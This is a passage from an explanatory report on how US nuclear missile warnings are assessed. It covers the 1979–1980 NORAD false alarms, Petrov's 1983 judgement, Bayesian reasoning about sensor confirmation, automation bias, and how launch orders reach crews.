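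"Medium confidence" is an awkward answer in a system whose rules require unambiguous warning. Hayes thinks it misleading, "if not delusional", to design procedures around unambiguous information, because real information is usually degraded. His criticism is fair for the first report, but "unambiguous" can also be read as a standard for the final assessment. The 2022 directive supports that reading because it states that the infrared satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

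### The senior officers

In 1980 officers assessed a possible attack in up to three successive kinds of conference. The first, a missile display conference, linked the duty officers at NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's alternate command centre in Maryland and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. It ended when the NORAD commander judged whether the data showed a threat. Hart and Goldwater reported 3,703 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, nearly seven a day, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America.

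If the threat still looked possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This happened four times in those eighteen months. A missile attack conference would have included the President, but nobody had ever convened one. In a later opinion piece for the defence website Warrior Maven, a veteran of nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars writes that nobody he has spoken to knows of any conference in which a President had to consider using a nuclear weapon. This is hearsay, but it fits the official record up to 1980. The military does not publish comparable counts today.

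Duty officers mainly ask whether the detection is real. When the discussion moves up to senior officers, they ask what the detection means and can consider the political situation, which no sensor measures. They can also order protective steps while the evidence is still doubtful, because those steps are reversible. For example, a bomber crew can start its engines and then shut them down. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent, since aircraft would have very few minutes to escape.

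People also follow rules for much of their work at this stage. The 2011 instruction scripted the voice reports for battlefield warning almost word for word, including the reply "Nothing heard" when a participant does not answer a roll call. If Missile Warning Center staff were uncertain about a battlefield launch, they had to describe the worst case and identify any information they knew to be false. Hart and Goldwater agreed that checklists would be very useful under the pressure of a real attack. But they doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and they asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the list and using their own judgement. Like a fixed rule in software, a fixed procedure for people can fail to cover a case, but a person may notice when that happens.

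Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who decide whether an attack is happening to be separate from the people who manage the response. Everyone they questioned agreed, reasoning that the two jobs involve different considerations and would both have to be done under extreme tension. They acknowledged that there had been little or no formal study of the question.

If Blair is right, the separation between assessing an attack and responding to it has weakened. He writes that STRATCOM, which plans and carries out nuclear strikes, has become more central to assessing signs of attack and notifying the President. It may even start the emergency conference before the Pentagon's command centre does. The President could then first hear of the threat from the officer who will present the strike options. That saves time, but it removes a point at which someone with no part in the response could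 object. Blair cites no document showing this change, and official descriptions still assign the assessment to NORAD.

### The briefing of the President

On the traditional route, the Pentagon's command centre may first ask the Secretary of Defense for approval to notify the President. If the Secretary is unavailable, it goes directly to the White House. Blair adds that the route can depend on personalities, and a STRATCOM commander who knows the President well might ring the President's mobile phone.

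The STRATCOM commander then describes the threat, the options and their consequences, mainly civilian casualties in Russia, and recommends an option. Blair allows about a minute for this. Saltini and colleagues write that programs at STRATCOM and NORAD present options and their consequences quickly, and do much of the calculation because time is so short. A President has no practical way to check a casualty estimate in that minute.

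The President can add knowledge the warning system lacks, such as how recent dealings with Moscow have gone or whether an attack would make political sense. The President may also ask for advice, but Blair writes that senior officials sometimes fail to join the conference in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join stay silent unless asked for their views. His timeline contains no step for contacting the Russian government.

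### What a second kind of sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, the practice of checking an infrared detection against radar, is the main technical protection in this process. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much it can add. In terms of odds, the rule is:

*odds of attack after an alarm = odds before it × (chance of the alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of the alarm if there is none)*

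Suppose that on any given day the odds of an attack are 1 to 100,000, or about one attack in 274 years. Each sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. (All these numbers are invented.) One alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990:

*one alarm: 1/100,000 × 990 = 0.0099, or a probability of about 1%*

The sensor catches 99% of attacks, yet when it raises an alarm there is a 99% chance that nothing is happening. False alarms come on 1 day in 1,000 and attacks on 1 day in 100,000, so nearly all alarms are false. If a second, independent sensor also raises an alarm, the odds rise by another factor of 990:

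*two independent alarms: 1/100,000 × 990 × 990 = 9.8, or about 91%*

Multiplying by 990 twice is legitimate only if a false alarm on one sensor makes a false alarm on the other no more likely. Now suppose that both sensors' data pass through one computer, and a fault in it makes both alarm falsely on 1 day in 10,000. The chance that both detect a real attack is 0.99², or 0.98, so:

*two alarms with a shared fault: 1/100,000 × (0.98 ÷ 0.0001) = 0.098, or about 9%*

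The shared fault causes a tenth of each sensor's false alarms. Engineers who studied the two sensors' records separately might not notice it, and they would wait 27 years on average to see one double false alarm. When both sensors raise an alarm, the possibility of this fault lowers the probability of an attack from 91% to 9%. Adding a third sensor exposed to the same fault would leave the probability at about 9%. When every sensor raises an alarm, the probability of an attack depends mainly on whether shared faults are rarer than attacks, and in this example they are ten times as common.

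Checking a warning with sensors that rely on different physics removes some shared causes of error. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite, but it doesn't produce a missile's radar echo. Faults in the computers and communication lines that both kinds of data pass through can still affect both. In 1980 the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts. NORAD also sent its own analysis, so each duty officer could compare two separate calculations. Data from the other radars, including the northern ones that would detect ICBMs first, went only to NORAD, which passed on the results, so the other posts depended on NORAD's equipment for that evidence. The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 both began in NORAD's equipment.

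The call to the sensor site is therefore worth making. In the 9% case, suppose an officer reaches a radar operator whose screen is not connected to the faulty computer. Like the sensors, the operator would miss 1% of real attacks and wrongly report missiles on 1 day in 1,000. If the operator reports a clear screen, the probability of attack drops to about 0.1%. If the operator also reports missiles, it rises to about 99%.

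Neither satellites nor radars can determine why a rocket was launched. RAND lists real events that could resemble an attack in both satellite and radar data, such as launches by the growing number of countries with ballistic missiles, or launches of conventional weapons on converted ICBMs. In these cases, the sensors would correctly detect a rocket, but people could mistake it for an attack. Dual phenomenology, or detection by both types of sensor, is good evidence of a missile but weaker evidence of an attack, so somebody still has to consider where the missile is going and who would want to send it.

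Saltini and colleagues write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensors detect a threat. That is hard to reconcile with Hart and Goldwater's description of satellites alone starting the process, or with Blair's account of officers notifying the President before the ground radars detect anything. The claim is consistent with both accounts if "alert" means a confirmed attack.

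Timing also limits the radar's usefulness. If a working radar detects nothing once a missile should be in its view, the probability of an attack in the example falls from the 1% implied by a single satellite alarm to about 0.01%. Before then, the radar would detect nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of a detection isn't evidence either way. On Blair's timings, the President's first briefing takes place during this earlier period.

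### How a crisis changes the calculation

The 1% and the 91% depend on the starting odds, which statisticians call the prior. In a crisis, officers would reasonably think an attack more likely before any alarm sounded. If the sensors stay the same and only the prior changes, the results are:

| Odds of attack before any alarm | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two alarms with the shared fault |
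|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100,000 (quiet day) | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 to 1,000 (crisis) | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 to 100 (severe crisis) | 91% | 99.99% | 99% |

In the severe crisis, one alarm from one sensor is as persuasive as two independent alarms on a quiet day. The pair of alarms caused by a fault also looks convincing, although the fault is no less likely than on a quiet day.

Nobody can calculate the prior probability of a nuclear missile attack on the United States from past attacks, because there have been none. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled the risk that the United States or Russia would start a war by misreading a false alarm. They used fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that lead to an outcome, and Poisson processes, which describe random events that occur at some average rate. Such a model can use data on past false alarms, but people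 have to judge for themselves how likely Russia is to attack on a given day, and two sensible officers' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

A crisis can also make false alarms more common, because countries move their forces and test or fire more missiles. In the middle row of the table, if each sensor's false-alarm rate rose tenfold, a single alarm would mean a 9% chance of attack instead of 50%. An officer who adjusts the prior for the crisis but assumes the peacetime false-alarm rate will greatly overestimate the chance of attack. During the Cold War, American planners reportedly took the threat to their sensors so seriously that in a crisis they would treat even an outage as a possible sign of attack.

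Prior expectations can mislead people in quiet times too. In 1979, low tension between Washington and Moscow made officers sceptical of a false warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. On 7 December 1941, the same kind of scepticism was disastrous. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts how two Army privates in Hawaii detected a very large group of aircraft on radar 137 miles away. One of them tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the contact, but headquarters told him the planes were friendly B-17 bombers. They were Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor.

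### Launch under attack

The President has only seven minutes in Blair's timeline mainly because of the option to launch under attack, which means launching nuclear forces after the United States has detected an attack but before the warheads arrive. The option exists because missile silos stay in one place, so an enemy knows where to aim.

American officials saw in the late 1950s and early 1960s that they might be able to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads landed, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive. The first missile-warning radars gave them about 15 minutes' notice, and satellites made the option more robust in the early 1970s. Soviet tests of a more accurate guidance system in the autumn of 1977 made it look more necessary. Bunn and Tsipis describe "simplified calculations" in which accurate Soviet missiles with several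 warheads each could destroy most American land-based missiles with only a fraction of the Soviet arsenal. They also note that land-based missiles made up only a quarter of American strategic nuclear forces, while submarines and bombers carried the rest.

In Blair's timeline, the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. The United States launches its silo-based missiles between minutes 22 and 27, after about five minutes spent sending the order and preparing the missiles, so the President has to decide by about minute 17. Submarines at sea do not face this deadline. In the timeline, they start launching between minutes 35 and 40, after Russian warheads have begun to explode.

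Since radar confirmation comes between minutes 10 and 15, the President has two to seven minutes to decide with both kinds of evidence available. On a quiet day, using the invented figures, the satellite alarm alone puts the probability of attack at 1% in minute 9. A few minutes later, the probability rises to 91% if radar confirms the attack and falls to 0.01% if it does not. A short wait therefore greatly reduces the uncertainty, but the deadline leaves little time to wait longer. A nuclear explosion would be the clearest evidence, and the United States has separate sensors to detect one, but by then it would be too late to launch before the attack arrives.

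A missile from a nearby submarine would leave even less time. If it flies for 12 minutes, the President would have to decide by minute 7 to launch even the first silo missile, and by minute 2 to launch them all. But the warning teams do not give their first statement of confidence until minute 4, and the STRATCOM commander does not brief the President until minute 9. NTI's estimate of two minutes to launch an ICBM would allow slightly more time, but every step before the decision would still have to go faster than Blair allows. Submarine missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, as Hart and Goldwater warned, so the people assessing the attack might lose their best information while they were still trying to confirm it.

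## False alarms and how well people catch them

The United States has never faced a real nuclear missile attack, so most of the evidence on how well its officers assess warnings comes from false alarms. The fullest records are of the alarms in 1979 and 1980, which newspapers reported and senators and auditors investigated. The government has since declassified many of the memos officials wrote at the time. In every known case, people found the error before anyone took an irreversible step. However, the system's design helped them a good deal, and the alarms that became public may not be typical.

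### Objects in space that looked like missiles

On 5 October 1960, echoes from the Moon on a warning radar in Greenland led to a report of a missile attack. According to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, the radar showed dozens of missiles and NORAD went to its highest level of alert before officials realized that the Moon had risen over Norway. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on an official history, adds only that people quickly recognized the report as false.

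A radar can make this mistake if its computer times every echo from the most recent pulse. Suppose the radar sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds (an invented figure). Radio waves travel 12,000 km in that time, so an echo from anything up to 6,000 km away returns before the next pulse leaves. If the Moon is 386,000 km away, its echo takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent 64 more pulses. Timed from the latest one, the Moon appears at a distance of:

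*386,000 − 64 × 6,000 = 2,000 km*

That is a believable distance for a missile. One remedy is to change the gap between pulses. With a gap of 41 milliseconds, the same calculation puts the Moon at 4,700 km, while a real missile would still appear near 2,000 km. A programmer can write a rule that rejects any object whose distance jumps when the gap changes, but only if someone has anticipated that the radar could detect the Moon.

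On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar wrongly identified a spent rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine. At 4 a.m. the Pentagon's command centre brought Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, into a threat assessment conference. Odom told Brzezinski later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of three West Coast radars had indicated the launch "with high confidence" and that the missile was predicted to land 150 nautical miles off the coast of Oregon. Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

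Hart and Goldwater identify the object as a rocket body about to fall out of a low orbit. A rule that excludes satellites because they stay in orbit fails when one is coming down. The predicted impact point in open sea was a clue that this was not an attack, since an attacker has little reason to aim there. NORAD's catalogue of space objects could have been more helpful. GAO found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that NORAD tracked most of the 4,000 or so objects with its less accurate formulas because its computers could not handle the more accurate ones.

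### November 1979: a test that looked real

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. The attack was a test simulation that had somehow reached the live display. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, which Odom passed to Brzezinski (Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. The system automatically forwarded the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

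NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, because the test was designed to resemble a real one. But within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon, whose command posts received some data directly from the sensors, noticed signs that did not fit a mass attack. The warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Staff at NORAD began to notice the same inconsistencies after about a minute. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, which rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

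By then aircraft were taking off, including ten fighters from bases in the United States and Canada and the airborne command post from which a President could direct a nuclear war. The President was not on board. Accounts disagree about the nuclear forces. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says bomber and missile forces went on "full alert", and the Union of Concerned Scientists also writes that their crews were alerted. Gulf News cites a New York Times report of a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert for any nuclear force. "Full alert" is probably an exaggeration, because although Brown had an interest in playing the incident down, he was writing a top-secret memo within two weeks of it, about orders that the White House could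 check.

Software for testing NORAD's new computer system, 427M, was already running when its output "inexplicably" passed to the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Four months after the alarm, General Hartinger, who headed the American part of NORAD, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

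Brown nevertheless assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. In March 1980, a simulated target was again mistaken for a real one, this time during tests of a new radar not yet in service. NORAD convened a missile display conference, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). The episode was much smaller than the November one and did not involve the same computers.

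A separate test computer would have been a better safeguard. NORAD had asked for one before the November alarm, but the request was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Pentagon paid $16 million for a test centre separate from the live system, and GAO expected this to prevent another such alarm.

Brown's explanation did not satisfy the White House. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* reproduces Carter's handwritten note that this was "a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately". David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the memo "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that he could not tell from it what had happened.

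### June 1980: the chip that typed twos

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In the early summer of 1980, a faulty chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The chip was in the equipment that turned finished results into messages, so the computers that analysed the sensor data were unaffected.

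On 28 May 1980, the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react. The fault returned at about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June. Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Carter a chronology four days later in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
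|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 missiles at SAC, soon 200 | SAC telephoned NORAD |
| Under 2 | | SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | 2,020 missiles at SAC | |
| 12 | 200 missiles at the Pentagon | The Pentagon convened a missile display conference |
| Soon after | 220 ICBMs at the Pentagon, all having already landed | The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | | The conference ended |
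| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

NORAD told SAC by telephone that it had no sign of a launch. NORAD's screens received their data by a different route, so they never displayed the false missiles, and NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. They had three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the missiles did not appear in any sequence that an attack would follow, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. (The Pentagon's staff were also well placed to doubt that 220 ICBMs had already landed.)

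NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by running its computers as they had been on 3 June, and succeeded at 3.38 p.m. on 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and bomber crews started their engines again, although programmers had added software after the first alarm to recognise this error. SAC stood down after 17 minutes. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for the second alarm too, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, puts the response below that level. Hart and Goldwater's count agrees with the White House memo.

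The repairs relied on both software and people. NORAD stopped using the format of an attack warning for its line tests and installed a screen that displayed outgoing messages. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every warning message. NORAD also added automatic error checks. The simplest check adds up the digits. If a message consists of twelve zeros, the sender attaches their total, 0. If a chip then turns one zero into a 2, the receiving computer gets a total of 2 instead of 0 and rejects the message. NORAD used a stronger version, a cyclic redundancy check, which is based on division. Neither version helps if the fault occurs before the sender calculates the check, because the check will then match the wrong digits. NORAD therefore added programs that compared each finished message with the data that had gone into it.

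Investigators agreed that the chip was at fault but could not fully prove it. Texas Instruments and two other laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the cause. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin.

### Which alarm woke Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later Secretary of Defense, who heard it from Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom then called again and raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the President, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

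The National Security Archive's 2012 account and an Inter Press Service article date the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, although it is another version of the Inter Press Service article. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November date.

Most of the other details fit June better. The June alarm began at 2.26 a.m., and SAC's screen went from 200 missiles to 2,020 about six minutes later, close to the rise in Gates's story. The June alarm lasted half an hour, while the November alarm lasted only six minutes, which would have been hard to fit three telephone calls into. The National Security Archive also quotes Odom as saying that he monitored the Pentagon's conference on the night of 3 June and found it "eerie". The October 1979 alarm also reached Odom in the middle of the night, but it involved only one missile. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined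 the June call with the cause of the November alarm.

By Brown's account, the military command centres recognised the June alarm as false within two or three minutes. The figure of 2,020 did not appear on SAC's screen until minute six. If the story dates from June, Brzezinski would have heard the larger number, and prepared to recommend retaliation, after the officers on duty had dismissed the alarm.

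### What gave the errors away

In November and June, the strongest evidence came from the sensors. Officers could compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, which had not passed through the faulty equipment. Their judgement was sound, but it depended on those data. An officer who had only NORAD's processed display in November would have seen a realistic attack and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

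The June fault was easier to recognise than the November one because it was random. The chip sent different numbers to different places, and the numbers made no sense as an attack. The November data were consistent and had gone automatically to several command centres, so two of the three June clues would have been missing. The remaining clue, the lack of warnings from the sensors, would also disappear if a fault affected the sensor data before they reached the command posts.

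Rejecting a warning because it does not look like an attack is also risky. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre when satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. He reported the warning as a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and Soviet ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

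Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, at a time when a mistake would have been especially dangerous. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) recounts that a presidential advisory board later concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year. But Petrov expected a real attack to be larger, and that reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. The lack of radar confirmation was a better reason for doubt, provided that the missiles should already have been in the radars' view.

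### When people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. It is easier to study in air defence, where crews actually fire their weapons, than in nuclear warning, where a mistake might start a war.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's software classifies radar tracks by features such as speed, height and direction. On 23 March it classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery fired, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Soldiers supervised the software in both cases, but they had very little time, and the software's label was much of the information they had. By contrast, an officer at SAC in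 1980 could call NORAD and look at satellite data.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested automation bias by asking members of the public in several countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were not trained officers, and nobody could die if they made a mistake, so the results don't show how often an officer at NORAD would defer to a computer. They do suggest that a short introduction to a system could make its operators trust it more than they should.

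A simple calculation shows why this matters, again with invented numbers. Suppose an officer who examines a false alarm properly recognises it 95% of the time, but in one case out of five accepts the screen without examining it. The chance of missing a false alarm is then:

*0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24*

Training officers to recognise every false alarm that they examine would reduce this only to 0.20, because it does nothing about the alarms that they never examine. A second officer would help a great deal if the two made their mistakes independently, since the chance that both miss the alarm would be 0.24², or about 6%. But if the same convincing display leads both of them to accept the warning on the same occasions, the chance is:

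*0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05² ≈ 0.20*

The second officer then adds almost nothing. It makes sense to give the two officers different information, for example by having one look at the direct sensor data before seeing NORAD's display.

The operators' side of the problem got some attention after June 1980. Hart and Goldwater list an MIT Lincoln Laboratory study of weaknesses in how people and machines worked together in the 427M system. Most of the other items on their list concern wiring, chips and software.

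### Knowing that an alarm is false, and being able to stop it

On 3 June SAC's controller sent the crews to their bombers although NORAD had reported no launches. His standing instructions were to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of attack. Brown (1980) explained the reason to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. In the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept some armed bombers in the air so that missiles could not hit them on the ground. By 1980 the bombers waited on the runway, so SAC had to raise their readiness on any warning, even one that might later seem unlikely.

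The Pentagon duty officer convened the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it also triggered precautions elsewhere. The Pacific forces' airborne command post took off and stayed in the air for several hours, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed before takeoff that there was no attack. People can also add errors. Late in the same episode, the Atlantic command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles, according to *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

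The Pentagon then changed the instructions. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the data arriving directly from the sensors. Budura, a NORAD staff officer, records that SAC would no longer raise its readiness until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived. Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a secure telephone line between the command centres would now stay open at all times. These changes let people act on their doubts before the bombers started their engines. But they may also make the bombers start later in a real attack, especially one that has damaged the sensors or communication lines.

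To the Americans, starting the engines was a reversible precaution, but journalists asked in 1980 what would happen if Soviet officers detected the American alert and raised their own in response. An unnamed defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter about the November alarm, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Americans could hardly blame the Soviet leaders for worrying.

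Time limits the officers more than their authority does. The November conference needed almost six minutes to reject the warning, which is half the flight time of a submarine missile fired from 2,000 km away. If the 200 submarine missiles in the warning had been real, most of the time available for launching the silo missiles would have passed before the officers finished their assessment.

### Whether the system worked

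Officials drew reassuring conclusions from the false alarms. Brown wrote after the November alarm that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly evaluated the machine's error, and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. In the State Department briefing *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it played no direct part in decisions to retaliate. The nuclear policy veteran who wrote for Warrior Maven also argues that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated.

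This is a fair answer to the claim that a computer almost started a war. Several people would have had to make further mistakes before anyone launched a missile, and the evidence against the warnings was strong. But that doesn't show that human safeguards "will catch all false-alerts no matter how they are generated", as Brown told Carter on 13 June 1980. Six days earlier, Brown had written that the alarms further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". His 13 June statement was advice on answering questions about the alarms, which may explain some of the difference.

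The serious cases are too few to show that people catch all false alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, and in each one people correctly concluded that there was no attack. A process that failed 53% of the time would still get all four right about once in 20 tries (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). In the same period, people at lower-level conferences assessed 147 possible threats without deciding that any was an attack, which would be unlikely if the failure rate were above about 2%. But most of these cases were probably much easier than the November alarm.

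They also test only whether people mistake a false alarm for a real attack. An officer who ignored every screen and always answered "no attack" would have been right all 147 times. A good record with false alarms is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the same people would recognise a real attack, and repeated false alarms could make them worse at it. Brown told Carter he was determined that the experience should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts on 3 June even after everyone had decided that the data were wrong. They asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack that began during the confusion.

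The President's part in the process was never tested. Military officers judged each of these alarms, and according to Senator Hart's questions to NORAD, even the Secretary of Defense did not hear about the November one at the time. No missile attack conference was called, which is good evidence that the early checks worked. But it also means that nobody knows how a President would handle a false alarm that got past them.

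Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, adds that the alarms came at fortunate moments. He argues that officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 offers some evidence against this, because false warnings occurred during it, some involving NORAD, and did not lead to war. Few people knew about those warnings for many years.

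That secrecy makes any success rate hard to trust. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data sent out by its own computers and communication equipment, although its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that this happened perhaps two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. The government declassified the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report on the repairs, only in January 2025. Some smaller cases have emerged in the same way. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) describes a seven-minute threat assessment conference in June 1978 that ended when NORAD found a computer mistake at one of its radars.

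Surviving records are more likely to describe errors that someone caught than errors that everyone missed. Staff who reject a false alarm can report it, but if they don't notice that a sensor has missed a test launch, there may be no report. If people ever accepted a false alarm and launched missiles, investigators might not survive to record the error. The record so far would look much the same whether the chance of such a launch was tiny or just small enough that it hasn't happened yet.

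Accounts of a false alarm can differ even when people caught it. NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start of the November alarm. According to Brown's memo, written a month before that briefing, NORAD's staff could not at first identify the attack as false. Both accounts can be true if "almost from the start" means after the first minute, but the briefers' version makes the human check look quicker.

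The repairs didn't end the false alarms. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events "have not stopped", and that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts did not process data identically. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, also wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not put forces on alert. GAO's auditors had written in 1981 that no system could cover every exception. The 427M system then had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions.

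After the June alarms, a White House official objected to a proposed independent study that might have given a better idea of how reliable the people were. In a memo published by the Office of the Historian, he wrote that there might be good reasons for a study, "but they escape me". He feared that outsiders would turn the warning system into "a circus or analysts' amusement park".

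## How a launch order and its targets reach a missile

As far as public records show, no American false alarm has led to a launch order. If one had, the President would have chosen among attack plans that others had finished long before. Machines would have carried the order to the crews, whose job is to check that it is genuine and obey it.

### Preparing the options

Planning starts with written guidance from the President on what nuclear weapons are supposed to achieve. The Secretary of Defense adds detail, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff passes instructions to the commanders. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook, describes how STRATCOM and the regional commands then nominate, check and select targets. Typical military targets include missile silos, bomber bases and command centres.

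Computers do more of the work after that. Engineers build numerical models of the targets to estimate what nuclear explosions of various sizes would do to them. Planners then match weapons to targets, using a measure called damage expectancy:

*probability of arrival = weapon reliability × chance of surviving until launch × chance of getting past defences*

*damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of enough damage if the weapon arrives*

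Take a missile that works 90% of the time, has a 95% chance of surviving until launch and faces no defences. If its warhead arrives, it has a 90% chance of doing the required damage. (These numbers are invented.) The damage expectancy is:

*0.9 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.77*

If commanders want at least a 75% chance of destroying the target, one warhead is enough. If they want at least 80%, they need a second warhead on another missile, which raises the chance to about 95%, provided the two fail independently. A computer can repeat this calculation for every target on the list, but a person has to set the required percentage.

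The chance of surviving until launch can matter even more. The 95% figure assumes that the missile leaves its silo before an enemy attack arrives. If it stays in its silo through the attack and has only a 20% chance of surviving, the damage expectancy drops to 16%. Planners would then need to assign eight such missiles to the target to reach 75%.

Finally, planners assign particular forces to the targets and adjust the timing and order of the strikes. They must also consider which countries the weapons would fly over. A President can then choose from the resulting options without working out any of these details.

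### From the President to the crews

Only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide who stays close to the President carries a satchel that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President can choose one of these plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. The President then identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries.

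The codes establish who is giving the order, and no one else has to agree that it is wise. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the President. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the chain of command. Officers must obey an order only if it is legal, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

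Officers then turn the decision into an emergency action message, which STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska can send to the crews, as Cortino and Murphy describe. Machines do most of the encrypting, relaying and repeating of the message, over telephone lines, undersea cables, radio and satellites. The *SAC Missile Chronology 1939 1988*, an official history of Strategic Air Command, records that a new digital network first allowed two-way messages with the launch centres in April 1988.

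If an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground, aircraft could take over. The E-6B can relay the President's orders to all three kinds of nuclear force and can itself launch Minuteman missiles. Another aircraft, the E-4B, serves as a flying command centre. (Cortino and Murphy write that one E-4B is always in the air. The Department of Defense claims only that one is always ready to take off within minutes.)

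### What the launch crew decides

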